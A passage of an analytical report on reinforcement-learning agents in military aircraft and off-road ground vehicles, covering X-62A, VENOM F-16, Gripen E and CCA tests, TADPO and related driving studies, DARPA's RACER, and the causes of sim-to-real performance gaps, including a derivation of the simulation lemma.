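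The number of flights against the crewed F-16 is not public, and the other figures are not enough to calculate it. The 12 flights of December 2022 included AACO's tests as well as ACE's. If the total of 21 flights includes all 12, nine remain for the other two windows. If it includes only flights with an ACE agent aboard, more may remain. Each flight also included several test points, so there were probably more engagements than flights.

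The 21 flights were not repeated trials of one agent, because several organisations supplied agents and engineers reprogrammed them almost daily. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the flights. Flying magazine describes this as daily retraining, with new control laws installed overnight for flights the next morning. But retraining changes the agent's decisions, whereas new control laws change how the aircraft carries them out. The line count doesn't separate the two. It is also a poor measure of learning, because a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights.

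Frequent changes during development allow faults to be fixed before the next flight, but flights made before a change are only indirect evidence about the version that flew after it. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight team could test each version in hundreds of simulated fights before choosing one, but no flight programme could do that with a real jet.

### The undisclosed winner

Breaking Defense reports that officials declined to release the agents' win-loss record against the crewed F-16, citing national security. Col. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said only that the agents "performed well in general". Hefron said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing.

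Two public remarks about how often AI wins do not settle the question. In December 2023, Kendall said that DARPA had briefed him on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters, and that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". DefenseScoop's account does not make clear whether he was describing the real flights, simulations or both. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told TWZ that the company's AI pilot won 99.9% of its engagements, but he did not name the opponents or the setting. That rate means one loss in a thousand engagements, and 21 flights are unlikely to have included anywhere near that many, so the figure almost certainly comes mainly from simulation.

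Kendall's phrase about the structure of the test suggests another problem, which is that even a published score would be hard to interpret without the starting positions. An aircraft that starts behind its opponent has a large advantage, and the September flights included both defensive and offensive set-ups. Eight wins in ten, for example, would be much more impressive if the agent had started most fights at a disadvantage than if it had started most of them behind the human.

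Kendall attributed the agents' success to speed, saying that a good pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and an AI needs a microsecond. The published systems are much slower than that. The racing drone Swift, for example, had a reaction delay of tens of milliseconds, which is still several times shorter than a human's. Faster reactions are an advantage, but no controller can remove the time the aircraft itself takes to roll and turn.

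The Air Force and DARPA describe ACE's agents as "machine learning" agents. Shield AI is more specific in *Autonomy for the World*, where it credits its X-62A work to "extensive reinforcement learning (RL) training" and adds that it used RL "where appropriate". This establishes that RL contributed to at least one developer's agent, but not how much of that agent was learned or whose agent flew each of the September dogfights.

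### Intercepts with a real sensor

After ACE's dogfights, Lockheed Martin used the X-62A to test agents for other tasks. In the Have Remy project, an agent performed manoeuvres to evade missiles. Army Recognition reports that Test Pilot School students took part throughout, from defining the threat to evaluating the agent's behaviour. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin's engineers developed and tested updates within hours and used lessons from the flights to improve the software.

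In April 2026, a project called HAVE HEAT addressed one of the main gaps in the earlier tests, their heavier reliance on simulated target information (Ryan, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, 2026). The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that finds and follows aircraft by their heat. The pod tracked a real T-38, a two-seat jet trainer, and sent its data to the agent, which steered the X-62A into position for an intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights.

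Using real sensor data is a substantial step because detection errors can mislead an agent, as happened with the interceptor that van Hamersveld and colleagues tested. A fighter's infrared sensor is far better than the interceptor's camera, but it can also lose a target or pick up something else, and an agent trained on perfect information may then respond badly.

Lockheed Martin's announcement gives 27 intercepts but not the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated. It also does not state how close the X-62A had to come for an intercept to count, how far away the T-38 started, or whether the T-38 tried to escape. The interceptor team in the Netherlands, with far fewer resources, reported its failures as well as its successes.

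Ron Fehlen, who heads Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division, said the tests showed that its AI could work "effectively and reliably" aboard "an operational combat aircraft". The X-62A is an experimental aircraft, although the sensor was operational. A count of successes also can't establish reliability without the number of failed attempts. Some secrecy is understandable, since the agent used classified sensor data and knowing the range at which the pod finds a target would help an enemy, but the number of failures would probably reveal less.

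Neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force names the training method. Lockheed Martin says it produced the agents with a system it calls "Supermassive", and mentions simulation and training, which would fit RL but also several other techniques. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives the official account of the flights but doesn't describe training. Alongside HAVE HEAT, the school tested rules meant to stop an agent from breaking limits set by its operators, and installed an agent from an outside supplier. The next upgrades include a radar, which would give agents a second kind of real sensor.

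### The VENOM F-16s

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, which limits how much testing the Air Force can do. A project called VENOM is converting F-16s from the ordinary fleet. In 2024, TWZ reported plans to convert six.

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was controlling one of these aircraft in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The conversion kit connects the agent to the F-16's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can move between human and AI control with a switch.

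The VENOM F-16s matter because they are close to standard aircraft. The X-62A can be programmed to respond differently for each test, whereas a VENOM F-16 uses the same software as other F-16s. Flying one well therefore shows that an agent can work with an existing combat aircraft. There is also only one X-62A, while a fleet of VENOM F-16s allows several agents to fly at once.

DARPA intends to use the fleet in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which is developing agents for combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. According to the test pilot's 2025 paper, AIR's aims include handling partial observability, where agents know only part of the situation, and "concept drift", where conditions change over time. The AlphaDogfight simulator removed these difficulties, among others.

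In its announcement, DARPA did not give the number of flights, describe the manoeuvres or explain how the agent was trained. It presented the flights mainly as a success for the infrastructure, which is a fair description of what they show. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said that AI could help people manage the complexity of long-range combat, but that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI". Valpiani had overseen the Test Pilot School during the 2023 dogfights and knew results that the public did not, so the statement is good reason to doubt that those dogfights had settled these questions.

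### Gripen E

Saab first flew its Gripen E fighter with an AI agent in 2025, using one from the German company Helsing. In November 2026, Saab announced that it had also flown the aircraft with its own agents (Sällström, 2026, *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen*).

Saab's agent controlled a Gripen E in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that the Gripen E's software allows engineers to install new AI programs without a dedicated experimental aircraft. If so, Saab can run agents on an operational fighter, while the US Air Force has needed the X-62A or a conversion kit. Saab wants the agents to advise a pilot or to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed ones.

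The account omits most of the details needed to judge the trials, including whether the opponents were real aircraft or software, whether the agent used the Gripen's own sensors, how many flights took place, and who was aboard. Combat against a real opponent found by the Gripen's own radar would go well beyond what AACO's agents did on the X-62A in 2022. Long-range combat against a simulated opponent, with its position supplied by a computer, would repeat that work on a more ordinary aircraft.

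Saab says it used "various AI techniques" to create the agents. They trained for millions of simulated flight hours, learning as the system evaluated their actions against set objectives. This is close to a definition of RL, so RL was probably one of the techniques, but Saab does not name it in this account.

The one million hours of training equal 114 years of continuous flying. That total measures computing effort, not skill or safety. If the simulator models a radar or an opponent unrealistically, another million hours will only make the agent better suited to the unrealistic version. Real flights reveal such errors, but the account doesn't say how many there were.

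### Uncrewed fighters

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets, without even a safety pilot aboard, designed to fly with crewed fighters. The first two designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance, have gone into production.

Kendall said that the success of ACE had contributed to his decision to go ahead with CCA, and DARPA expects AIR's results to benefit CCA. The Air Force's announcements contain nothing about how the new jets' software was developed or trained, so they don't show that the jets fly with RL policies. For now, the CCA tests are evidence only about uncrewed fighters in general.

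Both designs fired missiles in 2026. The YFQ-44A was first, launching an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert in a test the Air Force announced in July. The missile was inert and the target was simulated, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Earlier flights had checked how the aircraft handled with an inert missile attached, and whether it carried out an operator's commands correctly in a simulated environment. The firing tested the physical release, but without a real target it could not test whether the system would find and hit one.

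The YFQ-42A followed in November, also against a digital target. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that it was the first aircraft of this kind to launch a missile from an internal bay. Carrying a missile internally makes the aircraft harder to see on radar. The internal launch is an achievement in aircraft design, but it is little evidence about the autonomy.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that the program's aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. It also quotes Gen. Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, as saying that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

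The two statements are compatible if a person decides to take a particular shot at an identified aircraft and software carries out the steps that follow. They would be harder to reconcile if the parameters were broad. A pilot who approved attacks on anything hostile in an area for the next ten minutes, for example, would leave much of the decision to software. The Air Force's wording suggests the first arrangement, but it does not define the parameters.

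Kendall argued in 2023 that a side that keeps a human in the loop will lose, because people react too slowly. The argument is strongest for dogfights, where a chance to shoot may last about a second. It is weaker for long-range missiles, which can take half a minute to arrive, so an extra second for a human decision would matter much less. But human approval depends on a working connection between the operator and the aircraft.

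Later tests moved towards operations with crewed aircraft. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force controlled a YFQ-44A from an F-22 in flight in October 2026. In early December, two aircraft of each design flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the Air Force aims to have at least 500 CCAs by 2032. It is therefore buying these aircraft while still learning how to use them with crewed fighters.

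### What outsiders can judge

Most of the figures in the announcements measure activity, such as flights, hours and lines of code, and few measure performance.

| Aircraft and tests | Figures given | Not stated | Training as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2022–23 | 21 ACE flights; closest pass 2,000 feet | Number of engagements, wins and losses, automatic safety interventions | Machine learning; one developer names RL |
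| X-62A with infrared sensor, 2026 | 27 intercepts in 8 flights | Number of attempts, starting distances, the target's manoeuvres | No method named |
| VENOM F-16, 2026 | None for the flights | Number of flights, manoeuvres, pilot takeovers | No method named |
| Gripen E, Saab's agents, 2026 | Millions of simulated hours | Number of real flights, type of opponent, who was aboard | "Various AI techniques", in simulation |
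| CCA missile firings, 2026 | One announced firing by each design | How much of the flying and targeting the software handled | Nothing |

Agents have flown real fighters through demanding manoeuvres, and at least one developer used RL to build its agents. Outsiders cannot calculate how often the agents fail, and they cannot tell whether the agents improved between 2022 and 2026 because both the tasks and the aircraft changed.

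The announcements also do not compare the agents with a classical controller. Van Hamersveld and colleagues found that RL does not always outperform such controllers. A conventional guidance law might also have steered the X-62A into position behind a T-38, especially if the T-38 flew predictably. The intercepts therefore show that a trained agent can do this task, but not that it does it better than a classical controller would.

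## Ground vehicles: off-road driving and unmanned combat vehicles

Unlike a fighter, a ground vehicle can stop when it loses track of its surroundings. Off-road driving is still hard for RL because ground varies more than air and is harder to simulate. University teams have tested trained policies on real off-road vehicles, but only on a small scale. DARPA's off-road robots have driven much further and taken part in Army exercises, but in its account of them, the agency describes learned perception and does not mention RL.

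### Soil, plants and hidden rocks

A wheel deforms soft ground as it rolls. It may sink, dig itself in or lose its grip, depending on soil type and moisture. In the Carnegie Mellon University thesis *Off-road Autonomous Driving via Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Mundheda (2025) calls accurate modelling of these effects "nearly impossible" because natural ground is so varied. Sand, mud, gravel and rock can all lie within one area, and each requires different driving.

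A skid-steered vehicle turns like a tank, by driving the wheels on one side faster than those on the other. Its wheels slip sideways whenever it turns, so the same command can produce a tight turn on one surface and a wide one on another.

Plants make it hard to tell what is safe to drive over. A vehicle can push through tall grass but not through a rock hidden in it, and a camera may not show the difference. When the Carnegie Mellon team tested a policy trained in a simulated desert on simulated grassland, it finished only half the routes. It hit a rock concealed by grass, a hazard absent from the desert, and also crashed into vegetation. In a simulator, the map's designer decides which plants damage a vehicle, so the policy learns a rule that may not hold for real bushes.

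### Why long routes are hard to learn

The Carnegie Mellon team's main method is TADPO, short for Teacher Action Distillation with Policy Optimization. *TADPO* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle that receives its route as a series of waypoints. In simulation, a conventional planner placed these 80 metres apart using a coarse map. The map left out many obstacles, so a straight line between two waypoints could run into a ditch or a boulder.

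The reward was similar to the one for the Delft racing drone:

reward = (distance to the waypoint one step ago − distance now) + bonus for arriving − penalties for collisions, damage and jerky driving

Moving towards the next gate is usually right on a race track, but an off-road vehicle may have to move away from its waypoint to get round a ditch. It then loses reward for every metre of the detour before it regains any. If the policy has never completed a detour, its training data contain no evidence that one is worthwhile. Mundheda gives the example of a path through soft sand that looks best at first but traps the vehicle when it reaches a slope.

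Driving straight ahead often leads to a crash, so early in training a policy collects many penalties and few bonuses. It can avoid most of the penalties by hardly moving. When Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary PPO policy on the 80-metre waypoints, it drove at less than half a metre per second and never reached a goal.

Discounting adds to the difficulty. The team used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 decisions. Mundheda reports that the software on the real vehicle made about seven decisions a second, so the horizon is about 14 seconds. A vehicle travelling at five metres per second covers 70 metres in that time, which is less than the distance between two waypoints.

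Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026), at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, handled the same problems differently. In *MILER*, they set the discount factor to 1, so a reward kept its full value however late it came. This makes future reward harder to estimate, so they also gave the policy a measure of how much of the route remained. To keep the policy from learning to stand still, they started with small penalties and raised them over the first 2% of training.

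### A teacher with better directions

TADPO instead uses demonstrations from a slower program to teach the policy how to get past obstacles. The program, a planner called MPPI, simulates many possible paths and favours those that score best. It took about two seconds to choose each step, and in that time the vehicle would have travelled 11 metres at its average test speed of 5.4 metres per second. The planner was therefore too slow to drive a moving vehicle, but the team could pause the simulation while it worked.

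The planner added waypoints every six metres between the distant ones. The team used PPO to train a teacher policy to follow this detailed route. The teacher's task was much easier because its next waypoint was always close and the route already avoided the obstacles. The student, the policy the team wanted to use, received only the distant waypoints and had to find its own way between them.

About half of the student's training updates came from its own driving, as in ordinary PPO. The other half came from stored recordings of the teacher. For each action in the recordings, the algorithm calculated:

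teacher's advantage = reward the teacher went on to collect − reward the critic expected the student to collect from the same point

If the result was positive, the update made the student more likely to choose the teacher's action. Otherwise the algorithm ignored the action, because the student could expect to do at least as well in its own way. The algorithm also stopped reinforcing an action once the student was 1.5 times as likely as the teacher to choose it, a limit that works much like the narrow band in PPO. The teacher's recordings never changed the critic, so the critic's estimates continued to reflect what the student could do.

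The team also trained a student by imitation alone, using DAgger, which teaches a policy to copy its teacher's actions. On average, this student got between 58% and 83% of the way to the goal, depending on the terrain, but it never reached it. Small errors took it into situations that the teacher had not demonstrated, where it made larger ones. An earlier off-road system, *WROOM* (2024), also combined imitation with RL, but sequentially, with a policy that first copied a rule-based controller and then improved through PPO.

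### Simulated results against other methods

Wu and colleagues tested TADPO in a simulated desert on 31 routes not used in training. Eight had extreme slopes, eight had many obstacles and fifteen had both. The table gives the share of routes on which each controller reached the goal and its time per decision.

| Controller | Slopes | Obstacles | Both | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
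| MPPI planner, with the simulation paused | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 2.02 |
| MPPI planner, in real time | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| TADPO | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| IQL, which learns from the teacher's recordings | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| SAC, with the teacher's recordings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| PPO alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

TADPO was less reliable than the planner with unlimited time, but much better than the same planner in real time. To make the planner fast enough, the team had to shorten its look-ahead and reduce the number of paths it tried. TADPO's advantage was that it could quickly do most of what the slow planner did.

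TADPO's speed advantage would be smaller on a real vehicle than the factor of 60 in the table, because processing camera images also takes time. Mundheda reports seven decisions a second on the real vehicle, or about 0.14 seconds each. A planner would need to process images too, so TADPO would still be faster.

The test set was small, and the score of 0.85 on the eight obstacle routes can't come from one run on each route, because seven successes would give 0.88 and six would give 0.75. The difference between TADPO and the real-time planner is still too large for this to matter. The comparison with the other RL methods is also fairly convincing, since most of them never reached a goal.

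### Driving a two-ton vehicle

The team then tested a TADPO policy near Pittsburgh on a Sabercat, a two-ton, skid-steered off-road vehicle. The simulated vehicle had been a mid-size car, so the team had the policy command forward speed and turn rate instead of throttle and steering. That way, the policy did not have to learn how the Sabercat's motors and wheels produced a given speed or turn rate. Turn-rate commands had similarly helped the quadrotor policies of Kaufmann and colleagues.

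In simulation, the student policy had used an overhead view of the ground as well as images from a forward camera. The real vehicle could not easily produce a detailed overhead view, so the team removed that input and reduced the distance between waypoints from 80 metres to 20. An existing image-recognition network, DINOv2, processed the camera images. The policy was trained in a simulated forest and then drove the vehicle in a real one without further training.

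The Sabercat completed an 800-metre course with steep ground and tight turns at an average of 3.41 metres per second (12 km/h). On average, it stayed within about half a metre of the planned path. Wu and colleagues call this "high-speed" control, but it is an easy pace for a cyclist and slower than TADPO's average of about five metres per second in the simulated desert.

The vehicle did less well with obstacles. In 12 runs on a 120-metre stretch with randomly placed traffic barrels, the Sabercat averaged 2.29 metres per second (8 km/h) and completed an average of 71% of the distance. Wu and colleagues call this a high percentage of obstacle avoidance, but it measures distance covered, not barrels avoided or runs finished. At most eight of the 12 runs could have covered the full distance. If the unsuccessful runs ended halfway on average, only five runs covered it.

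For the real vehicle, the team reported the average distance from the path instead of the success rate it had used in simulation. It doesn't report how the unfinished runs ended or how often a person intervened. A vehicle that stops safely in front of a barrel could have the same completion score as one that a person has to stop just before a crash. The simulated forest contained similar barrels, so the runs test whether the policy could recognize a familiar obstacle in real images, not whether it could handle an unfamiliar one.

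Mundheda's thesis describes an earlier version, which used a different image network on the same vehicle, as showing "robust obstacle avoidance" among barrels on a gravel track. It gives no success rate for those runs and leaves tests on unfamiliar terrain and against deliberate interference for future work. Song (2026), in *Toward Real-World Autonomous Off-Road Driving with Reinforcement Learning*, reports later improvements to the policy and a version that drives among trees, both in simulation. The real drives therefore remain the main evidence of how TADPO performs on real terrain.

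### Half an hour of real driving

TADPO relied on a detailed simulator and no real driving data, whereas *OTTR* (Nagariya, Kalathil and Saripalli, 2021) combined a simple simulator with 30 minutes of data from each real vehicle. The simulator modelled only how a vehicle moves when its wheels grip perfectly, with no soil, slip or weight. *OTTR* used PPO to train a path-following policy in this simulator, and then corrected the policy with the real data.

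To make the correction, the researchers sent the vehicle fixed commands and recorded where it went. For example, a vehicle commanded to drive at three metres per second while turning gently might slip onto a wider curve than the simulator would predict. The training program then treats the wider curve as the intended path and the command as the correct way to follow it. This step is supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, so RL provided only the starting policy.

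The team tested the method on two skid-steered vehicles, the four-wheeled, 280 kg Warthog and the eight-wheeled, 1,590 kg Moose. The table shows the farthest each vehicle strayed from its path in each test.

| Vehicle and terrain | Simulator training only | After correction with real data |
|---|---|---|
| Warthog, grass | 2.5 m | 1.1 m |
| Warthog, dusty ground | 2.5 m | 1.2 m |
| Moose, grass | 3.0 m | 2.0 m |
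| Moose, dusty ground | 3.0 m | 2.1 m |

A short period of real driving clearly helped, but the Moose, which is 1.5 metres wide, still strayed by more than its own width. The policy used no camera. It followed recorded satellite-navigation points along a route that a person had already driven, so it did not have to detect or avoid anything.

On the grass course, the researchers compared the Warthog's RL policy with ILQR, a standard model-based controller. ILQR's maximum error was 2.2 metres, slightly smaller than the RL policy's before the correction but twice as large as the policy's after it. However, the abstract reports a 30% improvement over ILQR for the Warthog and 50% for the Moose, so the two figures may have been swapped.

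Too much correction made the policy worse. The Warthog's largest error fell over the first 30 passes through the real data and then began to rise, while the Moose's began to rise after 50. The team found these limits by driving several versions of the policy and keeping the best one, so the errors in the table are probably somewhat lower than a new test would give.

### A virtual vehicle to follow

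The Munich team also used a simple simulator, but avoided collecting real data by separating the policy from the real vehicle's physics. During a drive, the policy controls a virtual vehicle that moves exactly as the one in training did. A separate controller steers the real vehicle to stay as close as possible to the virtual one, and corrects the error if the wheels slip. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) had tested the same idea on a real vehicle, but left off-road driving for future work.

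Steinecker and colleagues also simplified the images. Their simulator shows only a map seen from above, without realistic trees or shadows, in which each cell is drivable, partly drivable (such as grass), blocked or unknown. A program generated 3,800 such maps for training. On the real vehicle, a separate network turns camera images and laser measurements into the same kind of map. The policy therefore never processes camera images directly, but it depends on that network to classify the ground correctly.

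The policy drove two real vehicles for a total of 17.3 kilometres on a three-kilometre test track, with no human intervention. It reached 33.6 km/h and handled hairpin bends and obstacles. This is the strongest of the driving results because it covers a fairly long distance and includes the number of interventions.

However, the track was only partly off-road, and the vehicle probably reached its top speed on the easier sections. In training, the policy was penalised for exceeding 1.5 metres per second (5.4 km/h) on ground that was entirely grass, because grass can hide obstacles. The limit rose with the share of pavement or gravel under the vehicle. The vehicle also drove the same track repeatedly, so the laps were not independent tests of new terrain. Even with independent laps, a policy that needed help once every 5.8 kilometres on average would have about a one-in-twenty chance of driving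 17.3 kilometres without help.

Steinecker and colleagues list TADPO's maximum speed as about 12.3 km/h, compared with 33.6 km/h for their own policy. But 12.3 km/h was the Sabercat's average speed on its long course, not its maximum. Their policy was probably faster, but the two figures don't show by how much.

### Which policy was first

Wu and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to deploy an RL policy on a full-scale off-road vehicle. Whether they were depends on what counts as such a deployment. Five years earlier, a policy initially trained with RL had driven the 1,590-kg Moose off-road, although it followed recorded points and relied on supervised learning for its final accuracy. Steinecker and colleagues also list an earlier system, Sim2Seg, as vehicle-sized.

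The claim is easier to defend as Wu and colleagues state it in their conclusion, where they limit it to "end-to-end" policies. These turn camera images into driving commands without a separate program that maps the obstacles. The Moose had no such policy. Sim2Seg first converts camera images into labelled regions, so whether it counts as end-to-end depends on the definition.

### An agent that responds to cyber attacks

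RL can also be used on ground vehicles for tasks other than driving. In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (2024), researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment trained an agent to respond to cyberattacks on a vehicle during a military operation. An unmanned vehicle has no crew to notice an attack and react, and it may be out of contact with its operators.

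The researchers trained the agent in a simple simulation, then moved it to a more realistic one and finally to a real unmanned ground vehicle. They conclude that simple simulation can be enough to train such an agent. The sim-to-real gap differs from the one in learned driving, because the agent deals with the state of computer systems and not with soil or slip. Its success is therefore little evidence about learned driving.

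### DARPA's off-road vehicles

The largest American effort in off-road autonomy is DARPA's RACER programme, which began in 2021 and was close to its end in January 2026. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) describes the programme's product as software that can drive any ground vehicle with suitable sensors, without satellite navigation or a pre-mapped route. In the first experiment, according to Army Technology, the vehicles made more than 40 autonomous runs of two miles each on six desert courses, at up to 20 miles per hour (32 km/h). The runs totalled about 130 kilometres, more than seven times the distance the Munich team drove.

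DARPA calls the perception system RACER's most significant accomplishment. The system predicts what the ground is like where the sensors can't see, such as beyond the crest of a hill, and makes the vehicle drive more cautiously when the prediction is uncertain. Engineers can retrain it for new terrain in a day, while earlier systems needed weeks.

The software includes neural networks, but DARPA doesn't specify the training method. The networks may have learned from labelled images or recorded drives to recognize passable ground, while a conventional planner chose the route. DARPA's account is good evidence that the software uses learned perception, but it provides no evidence of an RL policy.

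The vehicles also took part in Army exercises in late 2025. In October, engineers at Fort Hood in Texas used a heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November, soldiers at the National Training Center in California sent smaller RACER vehicles on long reconnaissance missions during a mock battle. This is more demanding than driving on an empty test track because the opposing troops can act unpredictably. DARPA reports a sergeant's approval but gives no figures for failures or human takeovers, so outsiders can't tell how reliably the vehicles drove.

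### Four vehicles at Fort Knox

On 15 October 2026, DARPA tested four RACER vehicles as a team at Fort Knox in Kentucky. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that satellite images guided one vehicle up a hill while the others waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two more vehicles advanced to support it, and a simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 300 yards (270 metres) away.

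The system used the satellite images to help find possible targets. A human operator could then review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also reports that a person has to approve any engagement. The system's autonomy was therefore limited to driving, searching and coordination.

US European Command had asked for the demonstration to explore whether such vehicles could find enemy forces ahead of its troops. Jason Gregory, RACER's deputy programme manager, said the aim was to discover the "potential operational value and relevant technical challenges". In the simulated strike, the vehicles passed information to one another and to an operator, but one success does not show how often they would miss a target or mistake something harmless for one.

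Besides driving, a combat vehicle has to use cover, choose when to move and avoid being seen, and a person or system has to identify targets. None of the trained driving policies does any of this. The closest published parallels are the simulated air-combat agents.

| Vehicles | What drives them | Role of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Warthog and Moose | Policy that follows recorded points | Trained the starting policy; real data then corrected it |
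| Sabercat | Policy that uses a forward camera and distant waypoints | Trained the policy, with help from a teacher |
| Munich test vehicles | Policy that drives a virtual vehicle, and a controller that follows it | Trained the policy |
| Norwegian UGV | Not the RL agent's task | Trained the response to cyber attacks |
| RACER vehicles, including the Fort Knox team | DARPA's autonomy software, with learned perception | None mentioned by DARPA |

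### Production and combat use

Armed forces are buying ground robots before these questions are settled. Williams (2026), in *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*, reports a contract worth nearly $20 million for vehicles to support ground-based air defence units. As with aircraft, the word "autonomous" in a contract does not show whether the vehicles use reinforcement learning.

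Ukraine already uses ground robots in war. Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, reports that many American models are more complicated than those Kyiv is buying, which are cheap enough to lose. A buyer may accept a vehicle that fails on one trip in five if it is cheap and carries nobody, but the same failure rate would be a serious problem for an expensive one.

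An unmanned ground vehicle keeps its driver out of danger even when a soldier steers it by radio. The spread of ground robots in Ukraine is therefore strong evidence that armies find unmanned vehicles useful, but it is not evidence that the vehicles drive themselves or were trained with RL.

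## Why performance drops outside the simulator

Outside the simulator, the flying wing oscillated, the interceptor turned away from its target, and the eight-wheeled Moose strayed metres from its path. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey, distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the world, from the performance gap, which is the drop in a particular policy's results. The term "sim-to-real gap" has so far meant the performance gap. No simulator eliminates the reality gap, but a policy can still perform well if it can correct for the differences.

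### Four causes

The simulated physics may be wrong because the equations leave something out, such as turbulence or a frame that bends under load, or use the wrong value for mass or thrust. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model the battery, although its voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of power. Training can make such errors worse, because it favours whatever earns the most reward, including commands that work only in the simulator. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy…* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a policy that switches from full thrust to none between one command and the next, which can make a real quadrotor unstable even if the simulated one tolerates it.

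Sensor errors can give the policy wrong information even when the vehicle moves as predicted. Many simulators add independent random noise to each measurement, which largely averages out over time. Real errors often persist, as when a position estimate drifts, and they can depend on speed, temperature or light. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes distance measurements that varied widely near the edges of objects when the background was far away. The team found that blurring the simulated images reproduced this better than the other kinds of noise it tried.

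Timing errors arise because real commands take effect late and measurements are already old when the policy receives them. A drone flying at 12 metres per second, a speed the Delft racers reached, covers 24 centimetres in 20 milliseconds. Delay is especially harmful because the vehicle has moved by the time a correction takes effect, so the policy overshoots and then corrects in the other direction. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) describes a flying robot that lands on its wheels. Its policy worked on the real robot only after the team added a 20-millisecond delay and realistic motor behaviour to the simulator. The update rate matters too, as the interceptor team found when its aircraft supplied data more slowly than the simulator had.

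Finally, the vehicle may meet situations that were absent from training, as the interceptor did when it chased a false target. More accurate physics would not have helped. Even a harmless-looking input, such as the time since the start of the flight, can cause this problem. When Chen and colleagues gave their policy this input, its value on long flights exceeded any in training, and the policy followed its path less accurately. They therefore gave the time only to the critic.

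### How small errors compound

Each command from a vehicle's policy changes what the policy observes next, whereas in most uses of machine learning, a wrong output does not affect the next input.

Suppose a quadrotor's estimate of its tilt is wrong by one degree. When the policy tries to hover level, a little of the thrust points sideways and accelerates the drone at about 0.17 metres per second squared. Without correction, it drifts 34 centimetres in two seconds and 8.6 metres in ten. The distance grows with the square of the time, even though the tilt error stays the same.

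The drift may also take the drone into situations it rarely met in training, where its commands are likely to be worse. This happened to the off-road policy that learned only by imitation. The initial differences can be extremely small, as when processor rounding changed the winners of simulated dogfights.

### A worst-case bound

The simulation lemma, a standard result, limits how much compounding errors can reduce a policy's performance. It compares the same policy's value in the simulator and in reality. The value is the expected total reward, with rewards discounted by a factor of γ for each step of delay. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so the maximum value is 1/(1 − γ).

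The lemma measures the simulator's error by total variation distance, *d*. This is the most that the probability of any outcome of a single step differs between the simulator and reality. If the chance of a crash in the next step is 0.1% in the simulator and 0.2% in reality, *d* is at least 0.001.

The value of a situation *s* is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows, *s′*:

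V_real(s) = r + γ E_real[V_real(s′)]

V_sim(s) = r + γ E_sim[V_sim(s′)]

Subtracting the second line from the first, then adding and subtracting γ E_real[V_sim(s′)], gives:

V_real(s) − V_sim(s) = γ E_real[V_real(s′) − V_sim(s′)] + γ (E_real[V_sim(s′)] − E_sim[V_sim(s′)])

Let D be the largest difference in value, in either direction, for any situation. The first term on the right is then at most γD. The second comes from the simulator's error in a single step. Since V_sim lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), shifting a probability of *d* from one outcome to another changes its average by at most d/(1 − γ). Therefore:

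D ≤ γD + γd/(1 − γ), which gives D ≤ γd/(1 − γ)²

With *d* = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, a policy's value can differ between the simulator and reality by at most 9.9 out of a possible 100, which is a useful guarantee. With γ = 0.999, the limit is 999 out of 1,000, so a policy with a perfect score in the simulator could score almost nothing in reality.

Part of the problem is the formula. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it adds up the errors of successive steps until they exceed 100% of the probability. They derived the exact worst case:

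D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d))

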